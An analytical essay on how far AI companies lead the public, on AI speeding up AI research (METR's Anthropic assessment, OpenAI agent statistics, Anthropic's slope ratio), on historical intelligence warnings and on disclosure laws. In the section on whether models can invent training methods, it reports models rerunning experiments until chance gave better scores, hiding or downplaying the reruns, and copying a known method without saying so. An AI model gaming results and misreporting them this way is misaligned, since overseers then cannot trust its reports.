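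These cases are a biased sample. Outsiders know about Mythos Preview because of a leak and an unusually detailed system card, and about the mathematical models because OpenAI wanted people to know. An ordinary upgrade might spend only a few weeks inside the company, and nobody would write about it. A company might also have kept a better model to itself for longer without outsiders finding out. Still, competition makes it unlikely that any company is holding back a generally better model for a year or more. The most likely lead in general ability seems to be roughly one and a half to four months.

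Competition does less to limit companies' lead over the public in dangerous skills, because a company can sell a model to the public while keeping its most dangerous abilities for itself and a few partners. Anthropic gave in to competitive pressure to sell Fable 5, but safeguards kept ordinary customers from using the model's hacking ability.

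## Could AI speed up research inside companies without outsiders noticing?

Much of the work that a company's employees do with an unreleased model goes into building the next one. If the model makes them faster, the company can get further ahead without buying more chips.

### The feedback argument

The argument describes a loop:

1. Researchers at an AI company use its best internal model to write code, run experiments and analyze the results.
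2. With this help, they find improvements to their training methods sooner.
3. The company trains its next model with those improvements, so the same chips produce a better model.
4. The researchers switch to the better model, which helps them more than the old one did.

In the formula E = C × A, the loop raises A, how efficiently the company uses its compute, while C can stay the same.

Suppose a company's physical training compute grows fivefold a year and its efficiency grows threefold, so its effective compute grows 15-fold. If AI then doubles the speed at which researchers find efficiency improvements, efficiency grows 3 × 3 = 9-fold a year and effective compute grows 45-fold, but someone counting the chips still sees fivefold growth. Since ability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, ability improves ln 45 / ln 15 ≈ 1.4 times as fast as before.

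Doubling the pace at which ability improves is much harder. Effective compute would have to grow 15 × 15 = 225-fold a year. If computing power from chips grew no faster than before, efficiency would have to rise 45-fold a year, and researchers would have to find improvements about 3.5 times as fast as they used to.

Some economic models predict far more than a doubling, with many years of progress happening in months, according to *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. For that to happen, each new AI model has to help researchers enough to more than offset the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Otherwise, the boost to the company's research fades.

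### From faster work to faster progress

The weakest step in the argument is the one from faster work to faster discovery. A researcher whose model writes a program in ten minutes may still wait days for chips to test it on. Coding is also only part of her job. If it takes up half her week and a model makes it instantaneous, she can do at most twice as much research.

Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code per day to its software as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what this means for their total output. He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before, and every economic model he tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled the staff's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

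If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and coding used to take half the time, even infinitely fast coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means either that extra code can partly replace other work or that much of the extra code is worth less. The second explanation is plausible. One reader commented on the forum version of Kwa's note that his team now tests product ideas more quickly but finds good ones about as often as before.

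Controlled experiments would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. METR (2026) had been comparing tasks where developers could use AI with tasks where they couldn't. By February, developers were keeping tasks they dreaded doing without AI out of the experiment. One said working without it was like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. AI probably helped most with the missing tasks, so the experiment could no longer measure its average benefit.

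OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that its agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in the research organization. Before June, they had done less work than the humans. The number of experiments per researcher had also reached a record, but OpenAI noted that it had more chips than in 2025. It called compute a limiting factor that could become more important as other obstacles shrink.

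Agents mostly wrote code, gave technical help and monitored training runs. They did very little high-level planning and needed supervision. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration* (2026), included success rates. Agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that take a researcher two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results varied widely by kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reported that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. Inference code matters for research too, because reasoning training relies on it.

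These rates depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over. If researchers learn what agents are good at, the success rate rises even when the agents haven't improved, and if they start handing over harder tasks, it can fall while the agents get better. In its September report, OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with unclear outcomes. The figures are good evidence that agents now do a lot of useful work, but they can't show how much sooner the next model will arrive.

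### Can a model invent a training method?

Someone has to come up with the improvements as well as program and test them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment on whether models can do all of this alone. Epoch gave 3,000 chip-hours each to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and told them to develop a new method for the training that follows pretraining, which had to beat a strong existing method. Epoch then compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had internet access or had seen the paper that introduced this method.

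On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and Sol seems to have copied earlier techniques. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains that came only from reruns, Sol's share fell to 15%. Fable 5 didn't improve on the existing method.

Both models also exaggerated their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, even though their reasoning had identified this as misleading. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. Anthropic's staff had seen similar behavior in everyday work. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview once ran about 160 extra experiments, many with identical code, to get a lucky measurement. Researchers lose some of the time a model saves them if they have to check every result.

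Newer models fell short even though they had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method, without saying so. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that coming up with ideas and carrying them out are both still obstacles.

The experiment covered only one invention, so it is weak evidence of how often models would succeed with others. The budget was also small, about 2% of the chip-hours that DeepSeek reported for R1's reasoning training. And a company's researchers can pick the ideas and judge the results themselves, so the model only needs to do the programming.

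Models do better when people have already defined the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reported that, after a short prompt, Sol chose the settings and chips for a smaller model's later training and ran the training script. An OpenAI employee later qualified this account. Before Mythos Preview's release, outside testers gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution rested on five insights. It found four, while Opus 4.6 found two. The testers thought an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to do the same. But the problem was unusually well suited to AI because the model could check its progress quickly and clearly.

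### Anthropic's slope ratio

Companies can also check whether their models are improving faster than before, instead of testing them on individual tasks. Anthropic did this for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Its safety policy sets a threshold for automated research, which a model crosses if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. Anthropic used to rule this out with a set of research tasks that its models failed. Mythos Preview and the models just before it beat top human performers on those tasks, so the tasks could no longer rule this out.

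Anthropic therefore built its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which it calls the AECI. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. To measure acceleration, Anthropic took the best score of each of its models and dropped those that hadn't beaten all their predecessors. It split the remaining models into an earlier and a later group, fitted a straight line to each, and calculated

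slope ratio = later points per year / earlier points per year.

If scores rose by 10 points a year before the split and 20 after it, the ratio would be 2. Anthropic tried the split at each of the three models before Mythos Preview and got ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

The range is wide partly because there are so few models. With a late split, the second line depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, whose score is uncertain because few benchmarks are hard enough to test it properly. A different choice of benchmarks could also raise or lower that score. Anthropic still found an upward bend after removing groups of benchmarks and models to check the result, but didn't know whether the bend would continue with later models.

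Almost the whole range lies above 2, yet Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold. It mainly argued that it could trace the gains behind the bend to specific advances by human researchers. In interviews, the people involved confirmed that they had made these advances without significant help from the weaker models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it is least able to support in public, because it won't reveal what the advances were. It gave outside reviewers some additional detail. Other outsiders could recalculate the slope if they had the scores, but they couldn't check what caused it.

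The slope also couldn't show how useful Mythos Preview itself was for research. It reflected whatever help earlier models had given in building Mythos Preview, and that model's own contribution would appear only in its successors. So Anthropic surveyed its technical staff, who estimated on average that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI, though their answers varied widely.

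Anthropic then estimated that overall progress would be less than twice as fast, because researchers also need compute to test ideas at scale. It said that reaching 2× would take a productivity gain about ten times larger, or roughly 40×. A simple formula for this is

P = Uᵃ,

where U is the gain in productivity, P is the resulting gain in the pace of progress, and a measures how much progress depends on researchers' output. If 40× is needed for a doubling, then a is about 0.19. The conclusion depends heavily on this exponent, which Anthropic hasn't published:

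| Exponent a | Pace of progress if staff are 4 times as productive | Productivity gain needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 1.3× | about 40× |
| 0.3 | 1.5× | 10× |
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 4× |

The survey is weak evidence. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and wording, and because people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In another survey on Mythos Preview, one of 18 employees thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the employees.

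Employees also overestimated what the model had done. In its first weeks inside the company, several claimed it had made a major research contribution on its own. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than claimed, and that sometimes the model had reliably carried out a human's plan.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

By the fall, Anthropic had newer models, and outsiders got a closer look at the company. METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29, interviewing around fifteen employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. A week later, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts METR's effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR took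 no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR compared the pace of improvement since October 2025 with the pace from March 2024 to October 2025:

| Estimate | Recent pace relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgment, for well-specified tasks | about 2×; 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |
| AECI scores | 1.9×, with a 95% range of 1.5× to 2.8× |
| AECI scores, other ways of analyzing them | 1.1× to 2.9× |
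| Scores with all developers' models included | 1.4× |

The last row weakens the case for a doubling. METR thinks Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the change, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

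That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's calculation in April. With an exponent of 0.19, AI would have to make researchers more than 20 times as productive to raise the pace to 1.8×, but staff had reported 4×. The newer models may have been far more helpful than Mythos Preview. Alternatively, progress may depend more on researchers' output than Anthropic assumed; with an exponent of 0.5, a gain of 3.2× would be enough. METR's estimate may also be too high.

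Outsiders can't tell which, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers speed up. METR could disclose that it had based conclusions on redacted material, but not what the material was. METR also said much of this evidence was open to several interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine them. METR's staff lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models, so they too depended partly on what Anthropic showed them.

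METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year. This is the finding that bears most directly on the feedback argument, and it is among the hardest to check. As Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, another name for the loop.)

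The result surprised well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15× to 1.3× this year, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial one. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because employees of the leading companies had been warning of this for some time and in September Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5×. Those warnings were public, but outsiders had few ways to distinguish them from a company's usual enthusiasm for its own products.

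### What outsiders would see, and how late

Mowshowitz's *Better Call Sol* quotes OpenAI as saying that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. An outsider watching the data centers would have seen almost nothing of this change, because the chips stayed in the same buildings.

OpenAI's September report describes an even clearer case. On August 7, the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Researchers moved other work onto the idle chips, making up for about 85% of the drop, so the total number of chips in use hardly changed. An outsider tracking the company's power use would have missed this major change in what it was researching.

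Outsiders could learn more from the scores of released models, but only after a delay. If the best models' rate of improvement doubled from 14 to 28 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, they would be 3.5 points above the old trend after three months, which is hard to distinguish from errors in the scores, and about 6 points above it after five months. Models reach the public perhaps one and a half to four months after employees start using them, so outsiders would see a clear departure from the trend roughly six and a half to nine months after the pace increased. By the ninth month, the best internal model could be more than 10 points above the old trend, about as far as R1 was above the score that the seven-month rule predicted. If the pace rose by a factor of only 1.4, a 6-point gap would take over a year to develop, even without the delay before release.

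A single high score could also reflect a one-time jump rather than acceleration. To look for acceleration, Epoch AI compares several trends that could explain the same scores, including a steady line, a line with one bend, separate lines for reasoning models and various accelerating curves. Analysts need several new models after a change to choose between these trends with much confidence. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could still have argued in November that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old speed. Adding recent internal models made that argument much harder to defend and raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7× to 1.9×.

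Better public tests would help outsiders notice a speedup sooner. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

Revenue is a more indirect sign. Todd (2026) calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualized rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of the rise in the growth rate came from Anthropic, whose revenue was growing about tenfold a year, becoming a larger share of the total. Sales also depend on prices and competition, so their growth can slow while research speeds up.

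Otherwise, outsiders must rely on what the companies choose to say, and when. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just under 2, which it thought more likely too high than too low, but it considered a value above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

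In early November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. After reading METR's public assessment, Cotra concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had already crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the project and hadn't seen the redacted evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on July 15 posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. METR published that judgment on November 5, 113 days after July 15.

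## What does the gap mean for strategic warning?

Strategic warning is notice of an important development that reaches decision makers early enough for them to act. METR's judgment about Anthropic's July models came 113 days late for anyone who wanted to act in July, but how much that matters depends on the action. Officials can arrange a briefing in a day, while export rules take much longer. Former officials say the US administration understood by December 2022 that Nvidia's modified chips were getting around its controls, and it banned them ten months later. Open-weight models now match the hacking abilities of closed ones in about four to seven months, so a government that needs ten months to respond has to start before anyone announces the first closed model with those abilities.

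### Why people are surprised despite warnings

Historians of intelligence have studied this problem mostly through surprise attacks. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), Roberta Wohlstetter described how several US agencies each held pieces of evidence about the Japanese attack. These signals were lost in noise, meaning evidence that pointed elsewhere, such as signs that Japan would move south or into Siberia. Bureaucracy slowed some signals, secrecy rules kept others from people who needed them, and nobody put the pieces together. The book's foreword attributes the failure to "a routine obsession with a few dangers that may be familiar rather than likely".

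In *Surprise Attack*, Betts looked at Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and three Arab-Israeli conflicts, and argued that intelligence services had generally given warning but political leaders didn't believe it. Wohlstetter's explanation implies that governments need better ways to sort evidence, but if Betts is right, better evidence won't help much, because leaders will go on waiting for more. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues that the traditional division of intelligence warnings into "ambiguous" and "unambiguous" ones gives policymakers a false sense of security, and that holding out for certainty can be disastrous.

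The Pentagon's Defense Science Board (2009) sorted capability surprises by how well the government could have prepared. "Known" surprises are dangers that officials already have good evidence of but haven't prepared for, usually because preparing is expensive or unpopular. The board listed nuclear weapons, attacks on computer networks and attacks in space. "Surprising" surprises are developments that someone might have anticipated but that were buried among hundreds or thousands of other possibilities. The board thought the main failure in both cases was in deciding which possibilities to act on.

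The board also found that true surprise is rare, because later reviews almost always identify someone who gave warning. This is less damning than it sounds, since with thousands of possibilities, somebody will have warned about nearly all of them, including the many that never happened.

The supporting papers of *Report of the Defense Science Board 2008 Summer Study on Capability Surprise* (John and Stein, 2010) report that armed forces are surprised more often by an existing technology used in a new way, or an expected one developed unusually fast, than by a new invention. US officials often assume that a rival needs as long as the Pentagon does to field a new system.

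By these definitions, AI hacking was a known surprise by early 2026, since models had been visibly improving at it for a year. DeepSeek was a surprising surprise, because before January 2025 it was one of many promising Chinese companies, and the people who praised it also praised others.

Calling a warning a success or a failure hides where it went wrong. Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, proposes judging it by degree on three dimensions:

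- **Analytical:** whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time.
- **Process:** whether the warning reached the people it was meant for.
- **Political:** whether decision makers took it seriously and responded.

She applied this to warnings about COVID-19 in the United Kingdom, Russian interference in the 2016 US election and Russia's annexation of Crimea, and found that performance often differed a lot between dimensions. Improving one can harm another. For example, analysts who wait for better evidence may be more accurate and convincing, but leave less time to act.

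### The Soviet bomb

In the late 1940s, American intelligence analysts knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build an atomic bomb, but they misjudged when it would succeed. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum sent to President Truman that July, called it "remotely possible" that the Soviets would have a bomb by mid-1950 and gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. The Soviets tested one on August 29, 1949.

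The test came about ten months before the earliest date and almost four years before the most probable one, so the size of the error depends on which date one uses. In *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a paper for the Hoover Institution, Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026) cite the same memorandum and say that the bomb came at least five years early, which overstates the error by either date. The CIA's director used the earliest date. He told Congress that the error was only "a few months" and that he didn't think the agency had been taken by surprise, according to Burr (2009), who edited a collection of the declassified documents. A senator called the error a "very bad mis-estimate".

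The analysts misjudged the Soviet bomb partly because they trusted a count of inputs. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) explains that Soviet secrecy left them with little direct evidence, so they estimated Soviet uranium ore reserves from prewar geological surveys. The United States had a near-monopoly of high-grade ore, which was at least 50% uranium, while some Soviet ore contained only 1% to 2%. Western governments had also restricted exports of uranium-processing equipment, and the analysts assumed that these controls were working.

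The analysts then used the American bomb project as a timetable. But the Soviets had spies in that project, German scientists to help them, and the great advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. In 1946 the analysts estimated that the Soviets would have a bomb between 1950 and 1953. Over three more years of analysis they settled on 1953, which made the estimate more precise but less accurate.

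Analysts had good evidence that their estimate of Soviet uranium ore was too low. In January 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure, in that quantity, had no plausible use except extracting uranium metal from ore. The shipments implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, far more than their estimated reserves allowed. The analysts kept their estimate and concluded that the Soviet program was going badly.

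People who expected export controls to keep Chinese AI well behind made a similar mistake. Analysts had underestimated how much usable ore the Soviets had, while observers of DeepSeek overestimated how many chips it would need. The chips it had admitted owning were enough. In both cases, there was separate evidence that the limit wasn't holding. For DeepSeek, it was the performance of V2, which anyone could download in May 2024.

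The United States detected the Soviet test quickly. On September 3, an Air Force plane flying from Japan to Alaska collected radioactive particles on its filters, and Truman announced the test on September 23. But detection only showed that the Soviets already had the bomb, and even that news spread slowly within the government. On September 20, a day after the Air Force's detection office had written its report on the particles, a CIA paper still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb.

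### Where officials missed DeepSeek

A warning has to pass through several stages to be useful. The National Research Council's *Responding to Capability Surprise* (2013), written for the US Navy, lists six, from scanning for signs of a new threat to the response of forces in the field. Four are enough for the DeepSeek case: collecting evidence, analyzing it, communicating the result and responding.

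Collection was probably not the problem, because so much of the evidence was public. The Cipher Brief adds a clue that analysts could have found without knowing about DeepSeek. Hangzhou, where the company is based, ran China's largest program of computing vouchers, which reimburse AI developers for up to 250 million yuan ($34.2 million) of computing a year. At DeepSeek's assumed rental price, that would pay for about six training runs like V3's. Someone following Chinese industrial policy would have had a reason to watch companies there.

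Knowing about the vouchers would have shortened the list of companies to watch, but it wouldn't have put DeepSeek at the top. The vouchers would have pointed to every AI company in the city, and DeepSeek already had its own chips.

The Cipher Brief argues that the agencies failed at analysis. Some Pentagon employees were already trying DeepSeek's chatbot, so senior officials' surprise suggests that nobody had explained what the company's progress meant. This is a reasonable guess, but the agencies' work is classified, and an official who had ignored a good warning might also say he was surprised.

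Langan Riekhof and Lin put more weight on communication. They argue that AI researchers in universities and companies had a more accurate picture of China's progress, but that government officials didn't talk to them often enough. According to The Cipher Brief, one obstacle was that intelligence analysts had to get through a lot of bureaucracy before contacting American companies, because their agencies treated such contacts as foreign intelligence collection.

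However, if OpenAI did tell officials how short its lead was, at least one relevant message reached them. More meetings with researchers wouldn't necessarily have changed the minds of people who had discounted it.

Langan Riekhof and Lin also see a failure of imagination. They think observers assumed that progress required more advanced hardware, and didn't consider that Chinese engineers might write software to get around the limits of the chips they had. Such software explains only part of V3's efficiency, since mixture of experts would have helped on any chip.

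The clearest failure to respond came earlier, when officials took ten months to ban Nvidia's modified chips after understanding the problem with them. They had the evidence and, by their own account, had analyzed it correctly, so collecting it faster would not have helped.

For DeepSeek, the public evidence points to a failure somewhere between analysis and response, but it can't show which stage failed. Only classified records could show that, so advice that targets a single stage, such as hiring more people who read Chinese or holding more meetings with companies, assumes knowledge that isn't public.

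### Was DeepSeek only a market shock?

One could argue that DeepSeek did not warrant a strategic warning because it surprised investors more than it harmed anyone's security. Nvidia's shares mostly recovered within weeks, and American companies kept their lead.

Langan Riekhof and Lin define a strategic technological surprise as an unexpected technological development that overturns core planning assumptions, changes a strategic domain and therefore requires a major response. It must catch decision makers unprepared, which can happen because of when a technology appears, how people use it or how fast it spreads. A fall in share prices alone doesn't meet this definition.

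They consider DeepSeek a strategic surprise because it overturned the assumption that China couldn't produce globally competitive AI. It clearly did so for many officials, but it is less clear whether it changed a strategic domain. R1 gave anyone with suitable hardware a strong reasoning model, but V4, released fifteen months later, was still about eight months behind the best American models.

The policy response is the weakest part of Langan Riekhof and Lin's case. They note that the United States created ARPA, a new defense research agency, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in 1957, but they name no comparable response to DeepSeek. They also concede that the definition of strategic surprise depends partly on how policymakers choose to react. Taken literally, this would let a government turn a strategic surprise into an ordinary one by ignoring it.

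DeepSeek seems to have been a strategic surprise, though a fairly mild one, because officials could have made some use of six months' notice. They couldn't have stopped DeepSeek from training V3 on chips it already had, but they could have planned for strong open-weight models from China and avoided public claims about the American lead that soon looked foolish.

Claude Mythos Preview meets the definition better than DeepSeek does. It changed what defenders of computer networks had to plan for, and governments reacted within months. Yet DeepSeek caused a much larger fall in the stock market, so share prices are a poor measure of what governments need to be warned about.

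### What the indicators can show

Langan Riekhof and Lin say that academic papers, patents and commercial activity give ample early warning of new technologies, and that the hard part is picking out the ones that matter. Several indicators are available for AI, and they fail in different ways:

| Indicator | What it can warn of | How early | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center construction | Larger training runs, or more capacity to run finished models | Often a year or so before the site is full | A building doesn't show who will use it or for what, and an efficient developer may not need a new one |
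| Chip purchases | Who could train a strong model | High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s were public knowledge 19 months before V3 | Smuggling and renting hide the real user, and totals often mix fast and slow chips |
| Publications | New methods, and developers who use compute unusually well | DeepSeek described V2 seven months before V3 and eight months before R1 | Most papers lead to nothing important, and the leading companies publish little |
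| Hiring | Which research problems a company takes seriously | Early, but with no date attached | People change jobs for many reasons, and a good team can fail |
| Benchmark trends | When ordinary progress will reach an ability, and when followers will match it | About seven months for Chinese models following American ones | New methods break the trend, developers tune models to the tests, and old tests stop separating strong models |
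| Internal use | What the next public models will be able to do | Roughly one and a half to four months before release | Outsiders see only what companies disclose, and employees overestimate new models |

The earliest indicators are also the vaguest. Officials who see a half-built data center have plenty of time to prepare, but they can't tell from it which ability to prepare for. Once a new model exists, the company's employees can describe precisely what it does, but the public may be only weeks from getting it.

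Combining indicators offsets some of these weaknesses. By the end of November 2024, an analyst could have known that DeepSeek's parent company owned enough chips to train a strong model, that V2 was unusually efficient, and that DeepSeek had released a preview of a reasoning model. Together, these facts would probably have justified a memo naming DeepSeek among a handful of companies that might match o1 within months. They wouldn't have justified predicting that DeepSeek would do so in January, or telling officials to ignore the other companies.

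An analyst also has to decide what to do when indicators disagree. In 1947, the CIA's analysts used the ore count to dismiss the calcium. They could instead have treated the calcium as a reason to doubt the ore count and kept a wider range of dates until they could explain both.

### False alarms

Reviews of intelligence failures focus on missed warnings because false alarms usually leave less to investigate. But a government that responds to every alarming indicator will waste money and attention, and its officials will learn to ignore the analysts.

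Suppose officials are watching 200 AI projects, 4 of which will produce an important surprise within a year. An indicator flags 75% of those 4 and wrongly flags 10% of the other 196. It produces 3 correct alerts and about 20 false ones, so only about 13% of its alerts are correct.

If the officials wait until a second, equally good indicator agrees, they get only about 2 false alerts, and an alert is right about half the time. But they catch only about 2 of the 4 surprises instead of 3. These figures hold only if the two indicators make their mistakes independently. SemiAnalysis's guess about DeepSeek's 50,000 chips appeared in many places, and an analyst who treated each repetition as confirmation would have counted one guess several times.

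How good an alert must be depends on what officials plan to do about it. Acting is worthwhile if

p × L > C,

where p is the probability that the alert is right, L is the harm that acting would prevent and C is the cost of acting. When p is 13%, the harm prevented has to be at least seven and a half times the cost. Having an expert read the V2 paper and test the model would easily have passed this test in May 2024. A new export rule based on V2 alone probably would not have.

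The system that detected the Soviet bomb had produced 111 false alerts before the real one, all caused by natural events such as earthquakes. Its operators could tolerate these because investigating a false alert did less harm than missing a nuclear test would have. After the 112th alert, they sent up more planes, had laboratories analyze the samples and consulted outside scientists before the president told the world.

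False alarms do much more harm when governments go straight to a drastic response. In 2002, US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was continuing its programs to build weapons of mass destruction. American forces invaded the following year and found no such program. Langan Riekhof and Lin include this in their list of strategic surprises, alongside Pearl Harbor and September 11.

The US restrictions on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 may be a smaller example. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* reports that the administration acted on an Amazon threat intelligence report, but that older Claude models and open-weight Chinese ones could already do what that report described. Anthropic called the decision a "misunderstanding". If CyberScoop is right, the order kept little from attackers. It also cut off the defenders in Project Glasswing from Mythos 5. Outsiders can't fully judge the decision, since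 the administration may have had other evidence.

Companies can cause false alarms too. OpenAI's mistaken claim about Erdős's problems in 2025 gave mathematicians a reason to doubt its later announcements, including the true ones.

### The Five Eyes statement

On June 22, 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, publicly warned about AI and hacking. In the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), six senior officials predicted that the most advanced models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defense. They put the timeline at months rather than years.

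Their statement came 76 days after Anthropic announced its Mythos models' abilities, which The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026) dates to April. It gave early warning only of the next stage, when many more people would have such abilities.

Even a short public warning can take on a new meaning by the time it reaches the people who must act on it. The agencies' statement gave no probability and didn't specify what would happen within months. CyberScoop took it to mean that hacking abilities like those of the restricted models would become widely available within the year, which is a sensible interpretation but goes further than the statement. Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said it underscored what his committee had been hearing, that China was months or even weeks from matching American AI. The statement doesn't mention China.

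The agencies were much clearer about what to do. They told organizations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security fixes faster, replace software that no longer gets updates, limit who can reach critical systems, and rehearse how they would respond to a successful attack. They acknowledged that none of this was new. CyberScoop noted that the advice had changed little in decades and that the agencies cited no secret sources.

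The familiar advice makes the statement less dramatic but easier to defend. An organization that installs fixes faster is better off even if AI hacking improves more slowly than the agencies expected. A false alarm would therefore do little harm, so the agencies didn't need to be certain before they issued the statement.

Events soon supported the agencies' timeline. Within ten weeks, Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that could turn Firefox's public security fixes into attacks before the fixes reached users. The agencies had warned about this delay between publishing a fix and getting it to users.

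It is harder to tell whether organizations followed the agencies' advice, because the agencies set no deadlines and asked nobody to report back. Until an attack, outsiders could not distinguish a company that followed every recommendation from one that did nothing.

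## What disclosure would reduce surprise, and what would it cost?

Companies already have most of the facts that would give officials more time. The main things outsiders don't know are how capable a company's best internal model is, what the company uses it for, and how fast the company's training is getting more efficient.

Ability is the easiest of these to report, because companies test their models before release anyway. Every three months, a company could publish one overall score for its best internal model, such as its result on the Epoch Capabilities Index, without revealing how it trained the model. A security agency could use detailed results on dangerous skills to prepare, but publishing them might show attackers which model is worth stealing.

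The company's logs can show how its AI is being used, including how many agents are running, what they work on and which systems they can reach. Few members of the public could make sense of such figures, but a regulator could, especially with help from an outside tester cleared to see confidential material.

Efficiency is the hardest to report, because compute multipliers change with scale and rivals would want the details. The best arrangement is probably for a cleared evaluator to see the details and publish only the rate of improvement. METR did roughly this at Anthropic in the fall of 2026, though Anthropic redacted much of the evidence.

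### What the laws require

Three US states have passed very similar laws. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, came first. New York's RAISE Act, whose final version is the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on January 1, 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect the same day. It passed the Illinois House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

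Companies can sign the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety chapter applies to models that pose "systemic risk", which by default means those trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP (Kris Yotam's wiki, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The EU's AI Office can enforce the rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones (SCL, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*).

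| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Regular report on internal use | Summary of risk assessments every three months | Same | Same | General description of safety procedures, with a full report only at release |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | AI Office |
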